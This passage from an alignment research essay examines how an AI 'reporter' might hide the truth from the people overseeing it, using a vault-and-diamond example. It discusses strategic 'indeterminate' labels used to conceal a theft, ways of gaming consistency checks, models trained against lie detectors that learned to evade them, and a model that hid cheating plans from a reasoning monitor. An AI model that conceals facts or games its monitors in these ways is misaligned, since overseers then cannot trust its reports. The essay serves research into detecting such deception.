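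A probe score of 0.5 is hard to interpret because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, it may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor. The experimenters could check this by turning the sensors back on and changing nothing else. If the probe's score then became confident and correct, the earlier score probably reflected the missing information. Uncertain scores from two probes would also fail to rule out indeterminacy if the reporter's information showed only that someone had either replaced the carbon or ground up the stone and remade it. The experimenters could add such incidents and train a probe to detect whether the two rules disagree.

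Testing the methods on the honest reporter would show how often they raise false alarms. With 400 incidents of a kind, the experimenters could measure a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent to within roughly 2 percentage points. They should also keep some types of theft, such as swaps by a courier, out of the probes' training and use them only in the final test. Otherwise, a probe might succeed by recognising the word "burglar" in the log.

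The experimenters could test whether the hidden "yes" was strategic by training a third reporter on the same incidents without rewarding concealment, and checking whether the false labels disappear.

The simulation would be easier than a real vault partly because its logs would describe stones, thieves and carbon in human terms, so the predictor would have little reason to develop concepts that people lack. A good result would show that the methods can distinguish the three situations when the facts are easy to express. The experimenters could make the test harder by giving the predictor only raw atomic positions, but they would still know what had happened, whereas an auditor checking a powerful predictor in a real vault might not.

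## How far do consistency tests for superhuman models extend to these labels?

Researchers already test systems whose individual answers nobody can check. Chess engines judge positions better than any grandmaster, and a forecast about 2040 can't be checked yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for answers that can't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only 40 per cent, a tester who knows nothing about football can tell that at least one forecast is wrong.

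Consistency tests for superhuman models are useful when evaluators can't check the answers directly. But these tests assume that every question has a true answer, and a question with no determinate answer breaks that assumption.

### Finding mistakes without an answer key

Each test pairs a relation R between questions, which a person can confirm, with a relation S that must then hold between the true answers:

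if R(x₁, x₂, …), then S(y₁, y₂, …).

The tester looks for questions that satisfy R but get answers that break S. For example, rotating a chessboard with no pawns and no castling rights can't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of the original and transformed positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, but put the chance at zero once Black had made that move.

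Severe failures were rare, but a search that bred new positions from the worst ones found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now very old models. On 10.9 per cent of questions, GPT-4 strongly violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100 per cent. The rate of strong violations was 12.5 per cent for paraphrases, 16.0 per cent for quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as world records, and 58.8 per cent for Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Prompting GPT-4 to consider the opposite question as well cut the negation failures to 2.9 per cent but didn't help with the other rules.

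One of the legal tests comes closest to indeterminacy labels, because the model could answer "undecided". Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but no longer did so when the record was worse. The same rule can be applied to the vault, where a more heavily altered stone shouldn't get a more favourable label.

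### Betting against a forecaster

Fluri and colleagues measured violations differently for each rule, which made the results hard to combine. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues replaced these measures with *arbitrage*, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that the diamond is in the vault and a 60 per cent chance that it isn't. If these are prices for tickets that pay $1 when the claim is true, a trader can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. Paleka and colleagues assume a market that shifts its prices as people trade, which makes the profit smaller. If the forecaster gives a claim probability *p* and its negation probability *q*,

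guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This comes to about 0.04 for the two 60s and about 0.01 for 50 and 60 per cent. Paleka and colleagues use that second value as the threshold for failing a check. The pair 89 and 1 per cent misses 100 by ten points, as 50 and 60 do, but its value is nearly 0.06 because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

They applied ten rules to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the actual outcomes. The rule that best predicted inaccuracy was that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of "P and Q". Violations of this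 rule had a correlation with inaccuracy of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that broke the negation rule more tended to be more accurate.

All ten rules together gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Scores on a general knowledge exam gave correlations almost as high, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the results may partly reflect that generally better models are also more consistent. Forcing a forecaster to obey one rule didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

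Later work mostly supports the link. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on one-day stock forecasts and found that guaranteed profits varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts in a 2025 experiment also reduced its arbitrage violations, although the training did not target them. This suggests that better knowledge of the world can make forecasts more consistent. But all of these forecasts were about events that would have a definite outcome.

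### Two prices instead of one

For the half-replaced diamond, neither "yes" nor "no" is the true answer. The tests can still work if they use the correct label in place of the true answer, and their rules then come from the logic of admissible sharpenings. Probabilities need more care because a bet on the diamond might have no agreed result.

Suppose a referee settles the bet and may use any admissible sharpening. In the earlier example, there is a 0.2 probability that nobody touched the stone, a 0.5 probability that someone replaced half of it, and a 0.3 probability that it is gone. A buyer who assumes the referee will choose the sharpening least favorable to them expects a payout only if the stone is untouched, so they would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if "the diamond is in the vault" is ruled true. A seller who makes the same assumption expects to pay out unless the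 stone is gone, so they would charge at least 70 cents. These prices are the *lower* and *upper* probabilities, and the gap between them, 0.5, is the probability that the question is indeterminate.

*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* compares such prices with the bid and ask prices of a stock market. In *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009), the gap between the two prices covers prices at which a person is undecided, for whatever reason, but the reporter's gap must represent only indeterminacy. If the reporter thinks the stone is equally likely to be untouched or swapped for a fake, both its prices should be 50 cents, because the referee has no choice to make in either case.

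The statistician Peter Walley gave the standard consistency test for such prices in 1991. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) restates it and describes how a computer can run it. The reporter *avoids sure loss* if no collection of bets that it would accept loses money in every possible outcome. For claims A₁, A₂ and so on, with lower probabilities *l*(Aᵢ) and any stakes λᵢ of zero or more, the following must hold:

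the largest possible value of Σ λᵢ(Aᵢ − *l*(Aᵢ)) is at least 0,

where Aᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A reporter that would pay 60 cents for "the diamond is in the vault" and 50 cents for "it isn't" fails. It would spend $1.10 on two tickets that together pay $1, as long as the referee uses the same sharpening for both.

*Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that avoiding sure loss is a weak requirement. A reporter could offer 30 cents for "nine tenths of the carbon is there" and only 10 cents for "half of the carbon is there" without being certain to lose, even though the second claim is true whenever the first is. The auditor needs Walley's stronger condition, *coherence*, which also requires each price to be at least as high as the reporter's other prices imply.

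The forecasting rules carry over as follows.

| Rule for single probabilities | Version for lower and upper probabilities | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases get the same probability | They get the same lower and the same upper probability | Yes, if the wordings agree on every admissible sharpening |
| If P entails Q, Q is at least as probable | Both of Q's probabilities are at least as high as P's | Yes |
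| Facts that count against a claim never make it more probable | Neither probability rises | Yes, if every admissible sharpening agrees on which facts count against it |
| P and "not P" add up to 1 | The lower probability of one and the upper probability of the other add up to 1 | After restating |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | For lower probabilities, the second sum is at least as large as the first | Only as an inequality |
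| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | Holds under each sharpening separately | Not for the lower or upper probabilities themselves |

To see why the last rule fails, let P be "the diamond is in the vault" and Q be "all of the carbon is original". Only the untouched stone makes both true, so "P and Q" has a probability of exactly 0.2. If the half-replaced stone counts as the diamond, the probability of P is 0.7 and the probability of Q given P is about 0.29. If it doesn't count, these probabilities are 0.2 and 1. Either way, the two probabilities multiply to 0.2. But an auditor who multiplied the two lower probabilities would get about 0.06, and one who multiplied the two upper probabilities would get 0.7, so either might fault an honest reporter.

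This is unfortunate, because the multiplication rule was the best guide to accuracy on the prediction-market questions. Paraphrase and negation tests are easy to carry over, but their results were only weakly related to accuracy on the news questions. An auditor can still use the multiplication rule on questions that have already been sharpened.

### The reporter that never commits

A reporter that labels every question "indeterminate" would pass these consistency tests. Its lower probability is always 0 and its upper probability is always 1, so paraphrases and negations all get the same label, and if P entails Q, Q's probabilities are no lower than P's. Nobody can profit by betting against it, because it offers nothing for any ticket and won't sell one for less than $1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes an adversary that searches for exploitable bets instead of working through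 a fixed list, but even that adversary would find none.

Other constant answers are easier to catch than "indeterminate". *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gave models statements about pictures along with their negations. A model that always gives the same yes-or-no answer contradicts itself on every pair, as Qwen-2.5-VL-72B did on all three tasks. A forecaster that always says 50 per cent is harder to catch. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes the negation and paraphrase checks and one of the conditional checks, and by their formulas it would pass seven of the ten checks in total. The three it fails are those whose arbitrage violations best tracked accuracy on the news questions. The reporter that always says "indeterminate" passes the restated versions of those three as well.

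*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the same strategy in a betting game. A bookmaker must post prices for a gambler who already knows the result. If the bookmaker has to buy and sell at a single price, the bookmaker loses money at any price between 0 and 1. If the two prices can differ, the bookmaker can offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1, and neither win nor lose, but then no one can infer the bookmaker's beliefs from the prices.

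On some theories of vagueness, this reporter would still have to answer "yes" to "either the diamond is in the vault or it isn't", but it could easily learn to make exceptions for logical truths and contradictions.

The auditor can do better by asking precise questions, such as whether the vault contains at least nine tenths of the original carbon atoms. That question has a determinate answer however many atoms there are, so the auditor can reject "indeterminate" without knowing the answer. This test exposes a reporter that always answers "indeterminate", but not one that does so only for vague questions with unwelcome answers.

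### Planting, charging and rationing

To catch the selective reporter, testers need clear cases of the vague question itself, such as staged thefts. Suppose the reporter falsely calls one in twenty staged thefts "indeterminate". A test with 50 staged thefts would then have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one false label. If a test with 100 produced none, the true rate of false labels would probably be below 3 per cent. These figures assume that the reporter treats staged thefts like real ones.

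The owner could also penalize the reporter for each label, but no fixed penalty works in the earlier payoff example. The penalty would have to be above 0.4 to make a false label worth less than a truthful answer, and below 0.3 to keep an honest label worth more than a false "yes".

A limit on the number of labels has a different drawback. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 questions are borderline and another 50 have answers that the reporter would hide. Without a limit, it uses the label 110 times, and 45 per cent of the labels are false. If the owner allows only 60 labels, the reporter can use 50 to hide answers and 10 for borderline questions. Then 83 per cent of the labels are false, and the other 50 borderline questions get a misleading "yes" or "no". The limit caps the number of hidden answers and prevents the reporter from labelling every question. It would work better if exceeding it led to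 an inspection instead of forcing the reporter to guess.

### Why scoring the labels is hard

Ideally, the owner would use a *strictly proper* score, which gives an honest report a better expected result than any other report. The Brier score does this for single probabilities. If a forecaster believes that rain has a 60 per cent chance, reporting 60 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and any other number gives a higher one.

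The owner might extend the Brier score by adding a fixed penalty for "indeterminate". But a forecast of 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. If the penalty for the label is below 0.25, a reporter that doesn't know whether a thief swapped the stone will score better by calling the question indeterminate. If it is above 0.25, a reporter that considers the question indeterminate will score better by saying 50 per cent. At exactly 0.25, neither reporter has a reason to prefer one answer over the other on score.

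Choosing a cleverer penalty doesn't help. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane generalised the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities. The following year they published a proof that no continuous score that gives each forecast a single number can be strictly proper for such forecasts. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that we can't both judge beliefs by their accuracy and let them be imprecise.

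A range, like any forecast, gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If some single probability scores better than the range in both cases, nobody should report the range. If none does, some forecaster with a precise belief will score at least as well by reporting the range as by reporting that belief. Either way, the score doesn't make honesty the uniquely best policy for every forecaster.

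The result applies only when questions resolve to "yes" or "no", so it rules out less than it seems to. In a staged incident, the auditor knows all the facts, and a panel can decide whether "indeterminate" is the right label. The reporter can give separate probabilities for "yes", "no" and "indeterminate", and an ordinary Brier score over the three outcomes is strictly proper. This scoring doesn't work in a real vault, where nobody can find out which label was right.

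Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, get round the theorem by adding randomness. The decision-maker rewards the forecaster with a share of the results of her decisions. If she always acted on the middle of the range, a forecaster who believed 50 to 70 per cent could just as well report 60. So she tells the forecaster only the probability that she will use each way of weighting the range, and picks one at random after hearing the report. The reward might then depend on any part of the range, and Singh and colleagues prove that an honest report is the forecaster's single best choice.

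If the vault's owner did this, a false "indeterminate" about a fake would sometimes lead her to act as though the diamond were there. She would lose money, and the reporter would share the loss. This would deter the reporter only if she discovered the loss and the reporter cared more about its share than about anything it gained by concealment. The proof assumes a forecaster that cares only about its score, but a reporter making strategic claims might have other interests.

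### What a failed check proves

When a reporter fails a sound consistency check, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. If it says "indeterminate" about the diamond but "no" under every admissible sharpening, either the label or one of the precise answers could be false. The failure also doesn't distinguish concealment from honest error or random variation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that adjusting forecasts until they agree can improve one at the expense of another. An auditor who made the vault answers agree might likewise change a correct "no" into a false "indeterminate".

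Passing a consistency test is even weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two families of frontier models on financial questions, varying each question in ten ways. They found that 60 per cent of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. This happened in both model families, so asking a second model to confirm the answer might not help much.

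Even a good check can produce mostly false accusations when strategic labels are rare. Suppose a reporter gives 1,000 "indeterminate" labels, of which 50 are strategic and the rest honest. A check that faults 80 per cent of the strategic labels and 10 per cent of the honest ones would fault 40 strategic labels and 95 honest ones.

| | Strategic | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check faults the label | 40 | 95 | 135 |
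| The label passes | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 faulted labels, 40 are strategic, or about 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all labels. A 30 per cent share is far too low to conclude that the reporter chose any particular label strategically, but it is a good reason to inspect the faulted labels first. Among the labels that pass, the strategic share falls to about 1.2 per cent. If the check caught just 20 per cent of strategic labels, the share would fall only to 4.5 per cent, and an auditor may not know what proportion their check catches.

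The same check could still deter false labels, even though most of the labels it flags are honest. The reporter's incentives depend on how often the check flags each kind of label, not on how common strategic labels are. In the earlier payoff example, flagging 80 per cent of false labels and 10 per cent of honest ones would discourage false labels and keep honest ones worthwhile, even with the milder penalty.

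An auditor might try to make fewer false accusations by running several checks and acting only when a label fails all of them. If two checks made their errors independently, 32 strategic labels and about 10 honest ones would fail both, and 77 per cent of the accusations would be right. With three independent checks, 96 per cent would be right.

But these checks probably don't err independently. Comparing answers under different sharpenings, judging a row of stones and reading probes for precise facts all depend on the auditor's view of which sharpenings are admissible. If the auditor has overlooked one, an honest label that relies on it may fail every check. Suppose this happens to 5 per cent of honest labels, each check still faults 10 per cent of them overall, and the other false alarms are independent. About 50 honest labels would then fail both checks, and only 39 per cent of accusations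 would be right. A third check would lower this to 35 per cent, because it would clear some strategic labels but very few of the honest ones that had failed.

Several checks can also miss a false label for the same reason. If a reporter gives the same false account of the carbon under every sharpening and in every smaller question, it will pass every check that relies on its answers. The auditor would gain more from a check with a different weakness than from another check of this kind. For example, the coin-toss test of whether stakes affect the labels doesn't require a list of sharpenings or truthful answers about carbon.

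## Could a reporter learn to pass every check?

A developer with good consistency checks will be tempted to use them in training, lowering the reporter's score whenever its answers are inconsistent. The reporter might then become honest, or it might find another way to be consistent. Christiano and colleagues studied this problem for ordinary yes-or-no questions, and much of what they found also applies to indeterminacy labels.

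### Penalising stories that clash

The human simulator treats each case separately, so its answers about different pieces of footage need not be consistent. Christiano and colleagues suggest exploiting this. Suppose a thief hides the pedestal behind a screen showing a picture of the diamond. The screen tears in one run of the vault but not in another, almost identical run. A reporter that mentions tampering only when the screen tears is probably describing what a viewer would notice.

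To turn this into a penalty, the developer runs the predictor on many inputs, collects the reporter's answers, and has a person judge how implausible the overall pattern is. Training then minimises

error on questions with known answers + λ × implausibility of the pattern,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A dishonest reporter is then like a suspect whose accomplice is being questioned in another room. Each has to tell a story that fits the other's without knowing what the other has been asked. In complexity theory, a lone prover can work out its most convincing answers with a moderate amount of memory, but two provers who can't communicate need a joint plan for every question either might be asked, and finding the most convincing plan can take more than exponential time. If the developer picks inputs at random, the reporter doesn't know which other answers its current one has to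 match, so telling the truth might take the least computation.

### A suspicious correlation

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some range of action sequences, the SmartVault stops him 1 per cent of the time and tampers with the camera another 1 per cent of the time, so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2 per cent of runs.

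Some sequences have an innocuous-looking feature, X, such as reading one memory location repeatedly. Doing this can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards taking over the camera. The predictor represents this, so given X it puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. A person can notice X but doesn't know what it does, so they leave the chance at 1 per cent.

The human simulator uses the predictor's forecast of the footage but interprets the footage as a person would. Given X, the diamond looks safe in about half of the runs. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally rare, and so about equally likely to explain a diamond that looks safe. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of runs and a safe diamond in about 25 per cent. It hardly ever reports both, because either one alone explains the footage.

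| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

(The human simulator's 0.5 per cent seems to be a share of the runs in which the diamond looks safe. As a share of all runs with X, it would be about 0.25 per cent, which makes the pattern slightly more suspicious.)

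The human simulator's answers are strongly anticorrelated only because it interprets the predictor's footage with the wrong model. An auditor can detect this without understanding X. The diamond looks safe in 50 per cent of runs with X, but the auditor expected 2 per cent, so X must matter somehow. A penalty for negative correlation in such cases then falls more heavily on the human simulator than on the direct translator.

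The true events may not be exactly independent, since the SmartVault might have the resources for only one of them. But the human simulator would still show the stronger negative correlation. If people overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, the false correlation would be positive, so the auditor has to check the direction first.

### The look consistent game

With the penalty in place, a dishonest reporter has to give answers that look consistent in every comparison a person can make between them. Christiano and colleagues call this the "look consistent game". The penalty fails if some dishonest strategy can win the game with less computation than honest translation needs.

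Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some dishonest strategy that passes every check. If there weren't, the checks alone would determine the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple theories to choose between several consistent stories. In the example above, a reporter that could detect which correlation looked suspicious could adjust its answers to remove it. It might look more consistent than the direct translator, because people's expectations contain errors and honest answers sometimes violate them. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this makes the approach unworkable.

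The strategy may also take little computation. The constraints on the reporter depend mostly on what people believe, and they don't grow as the predictor gets larger. The reporter does need to find out where people's expectations are wrong, which could mean running the predictor many times, but running a model slightly better than the human one might be enough. Suppose the human model has N variables, this intermediate model has 2N, and the predictor has a trillion times N. Running the intermediate model a thousand times would involve 2,000N variables, or one for every 500 million in the predictor.

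Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some check may well give honesty a large advantage. The penalty could also help without making honesty the best strategy. If translating the predictor's state were a useful shortcut for passing the checks, even a dishonest reporter would have to learn how to do it, and developers could try to extract that ability. Christiano and colleagues think better penalties might achieve this, but put the chance below 50 per cent.

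### Is a false "indeterminate" cheaper to defend?

No published work seems to compare how hard it is for a reporter to maintain a false "yes" and a false "indeterminate". The logic of the labels gives some guidance about which is harder, but that guidance is mixed.

Suppose the stone is a fake, and the auditor asks about ten claims that follow from "the diamond is in the vault", such as "the diamond is in the building". A reporter that has falsely said "yes" must say "yes" to all ten. One that has said "indeterminate" may answer either "yes" or "indeterminate" to each, which allows up to 1,024 patterns of answers instead of one. (The number is smaller if the ten claims constrain each other.)

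But the label rules out a "yes" to any claim that would settle the question. For example, the reporter can't say "yes" to the claim that the diamond never left its pedestal, even though the footage suggests this.

A reporter that falsely answers "yes" can also simply say that nothing happened. People know how an undisturbed diamond behaves, so the human simulator can supply every detail. To defend "indeterminate" with false facts, a reporter has to invent an event that divides the sharpenings, such as a gradual replacement of the carbon, and then explain where the old carbon went and how long the work took. Over many cases, these inventions may leave a pattern. For example, if a reporter claims in 40 runs that someone replaced the carbon over several weeks, but 25 of those runs lasted one night, the auditor can reject those 25 claims without knowing what happened.

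However, the reporter doesn't have to invent any facts. It can disclose the swap and rely on an unusual sharpening, such as the one based on a crystal pattern. Its answers about carbon, doors and thieves would all be true, so comparing them would reveal no inconsistency. Finding a sharpening that people will accept depends more on people than on the vault, so the work required might not grow much with the size of the predictor. ARC expects cheating to take little work under those conditions.

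The auditor's expectations are also weaker here. People know that objects tend to stay where they are, but few could say how many questions about a vault should be borderline. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals submitted after the original report, describes a similar weakness. A reporter can answer a question arbitrarily without contradicting itself if people are unsure of the answer and little else depends on it, as with what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The review focuses on reporters that use this freedom to send coded information to another AI, but a reporter could also use it to hide a theft.

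A penalty for giving an "implausible" number of labels could punish an honest reporter, because a powerful system's plans might produce many objects that human words don't cover.

A false account of the facts is harder to maintain when the reporter can't predict which sharpenings the auditor will use. If the auditor always uses the same two sharpenings, the reporter can learn to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If the auditor draws them from a long list and starts a new session each time, every answer has to fit the same account of the stone.

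But all the sessions run the same model on the same predictor state, so they may invent the same account. A long list of sharpenings may also be a weak test. If the auditor asked whether at least 1 per cent of the carbon remains, then at least 2 per cent, and so on up to 99, the reporter could answer all 99 questions from one made-up figure. Sharpenings that depend on different facts, such as the stone's origin, its movements and its internal flaws, would be a better test. None of this helps against a reporter that admits the swap and relies on a strange sharpening.

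### Keeping a check out of training

The auditor could instead run the checks only after training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post, argues that this matters more than people expect. In its example, 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI. In the example, 90 per cent of aligned AIs and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass a test, but a small change to its weights is enough to make a misaligned AI pass.

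If the developer penalises failing the test during training, misaligned AIs will probably become undetectable. An AI that passes would then have only about a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. Suppose instead that the developer trains without the test, discards any AI that fails, and tries another idea. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass, so an AI that passed would have a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. The developer would need between five and six attempts on average to get an AI that passed.

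The post describes its figure for training as an intuition, not a theorem. The benefit is also small when the test is poor. If 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned AIs are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance of alignment rises to only about 2 per cent. A commenter adds that the ideas may well succeed or fail together, in which case further attempts wouldn't help much.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a sharp division between training and testing. It points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that some measures are better used for training and others for testing. A developer might train a reporter on paraphrases and negations but reserve staged thefts and the coin-toss test of stakes for testing. Even the reserved checks would gradually lose value if the developer kept using their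 results to choose the next training method.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector helps label training data. Each of their 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on a model's activations. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie lost 1.

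If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3*t*, so honesty is rewarded more once *t* is above one third. The detector caught between about 35 and 99.8 per cent of lies, depending on how many false alarms Cundy and Gleave allowed. Yet some models trained with a method called GRPO evaded it and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. Under GRPO, a model writes its own replies during training, so it can discover the kinds of lies that the detector misses. The detector relied partly on a reply's wording, which may have given the models something to exploit.

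GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of replies and so explores less, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

Cundy and Gleave also describe mixed results from earlier work. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, the model changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor. Papadatos and Freedman used a probe for flattery to help choose among candidate replies, which reduced flattery.

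These findings may not apply directly to indeterminacy labels. Cundy and Gleave used models with at most 8 billion parameters and counted a reply as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the facts. A reply like "It depends what you mean by unusual" might not have counted as deceptive. If such a reply also went unpenalized in training, a model that explored enough could learn to use it.

An experimenter could test this by training a reporter against one check, such as paraphrase, and then using staged thefts to see how many false labels remained. If the other checks still caught them, it would make sense to keep some checks out of training. If the other checks had also become worse at catching them, they probably shared a weakness with the one used in training.

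### Why do the answers agree?

Two reporters can be consistent for different reasons. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer that the diamond is in the room at ten minutes and still there at eleven. The direct translator gives these answers because the predictor represents a diamond that stays in place, while the human simulator searches for a coherent account of events.

Christiano and colleagues suggest training a reporter together with a *reason* for its consistency, which is roughly a way to verify that its answers will agree. Running the reporter on many inputs would count as a reason, but a shorter one would be better. For example, the reason might be that a neuron representing "diamond in the room at ten minutes" is strongly connected to one representing "diamond in the room at eleven minutes". Training could favour simple reasons, or reasons that depend on the predictor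 instead of the reporter. A reporter that had learned to game the checks would do badly, because the reason for its consistency would include its estimate of what the checks test.

This approach most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021, but they admitted that they had no good answer to what a reason is or what to do with one. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* later described a similar idea, that sensor readings normally make sense together because they reflect a coherent world, while a convincing fake makes sense because somebody designed it to. The center also published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, roughly the assumption that things are unrelated until there is evidence of a connection. It called this open problem central to its approach at the time.

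An indeterminacy label would be harder to judge by the reasons for it. Even an honest "indeterminate" depends partly on how people use the words "the diamond", so the reason for it has to include a model of people. The developer would need to distinguish a reporter that represents how people use the words from one that represents what an auditor will accept. When the auditor is a competent speaker of the language, the two reporters will look much alike.

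### Using several reporters

Christiano and colleagues also considered what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI and they had little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned to imitate people, who would see nothing wrong. So a warning that people wouldn't have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it.

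If each of ten reporters independently has a one in five chance of being a direct translator, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one is, but less than a 1 per cent chance that most are. Requiring agreement would therefore lose most of the benefit of having ten reporters. The Alignment Research Center rejected proposals to select reporters that agree with each other, because this helps only if some of them are already direct translators. If training favours human simulators, such a rule will usually help them more than it helps direct translators.

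The 89 per cent figure depends on the reporters being independent. If every training method favours human simulators, all ten may fail together. Christiano and colleagues add that a warning from a single reporter stops being good evidence once developers train reporters to sound alarming or to disagree for the sake of variety. They had no good method for writing the consistency checks to use alongside the reporters, and would have relied on skilled people to devise them case by case. They also expected the approach to fail for models large enough to learn or plan internally.

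When reporters can answer "indeterminate", the owner also has to decide which answers count as warnings. The only warning may come from a direct translator that answers "indeterminate" while human simulators answer "yes", or that answers "no" while other reporters falsely answer "indeterminate". The owner should therefore act on the worst answer she gets, ranking "no" as worst, then "indeterminate", then "yes".

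This rule exposes a false "indeterminate" only if at least one reporter answers "no". Ten reporters trained with the same reward for answering "indeterminate" could all learn to give that answer in the same cases. The developer should vary that reward, and perhaps train one reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no". That reporter might raise false alarms about half-replaced stones, but it couldn't avoid a question about a fake by calling it indeterminate.
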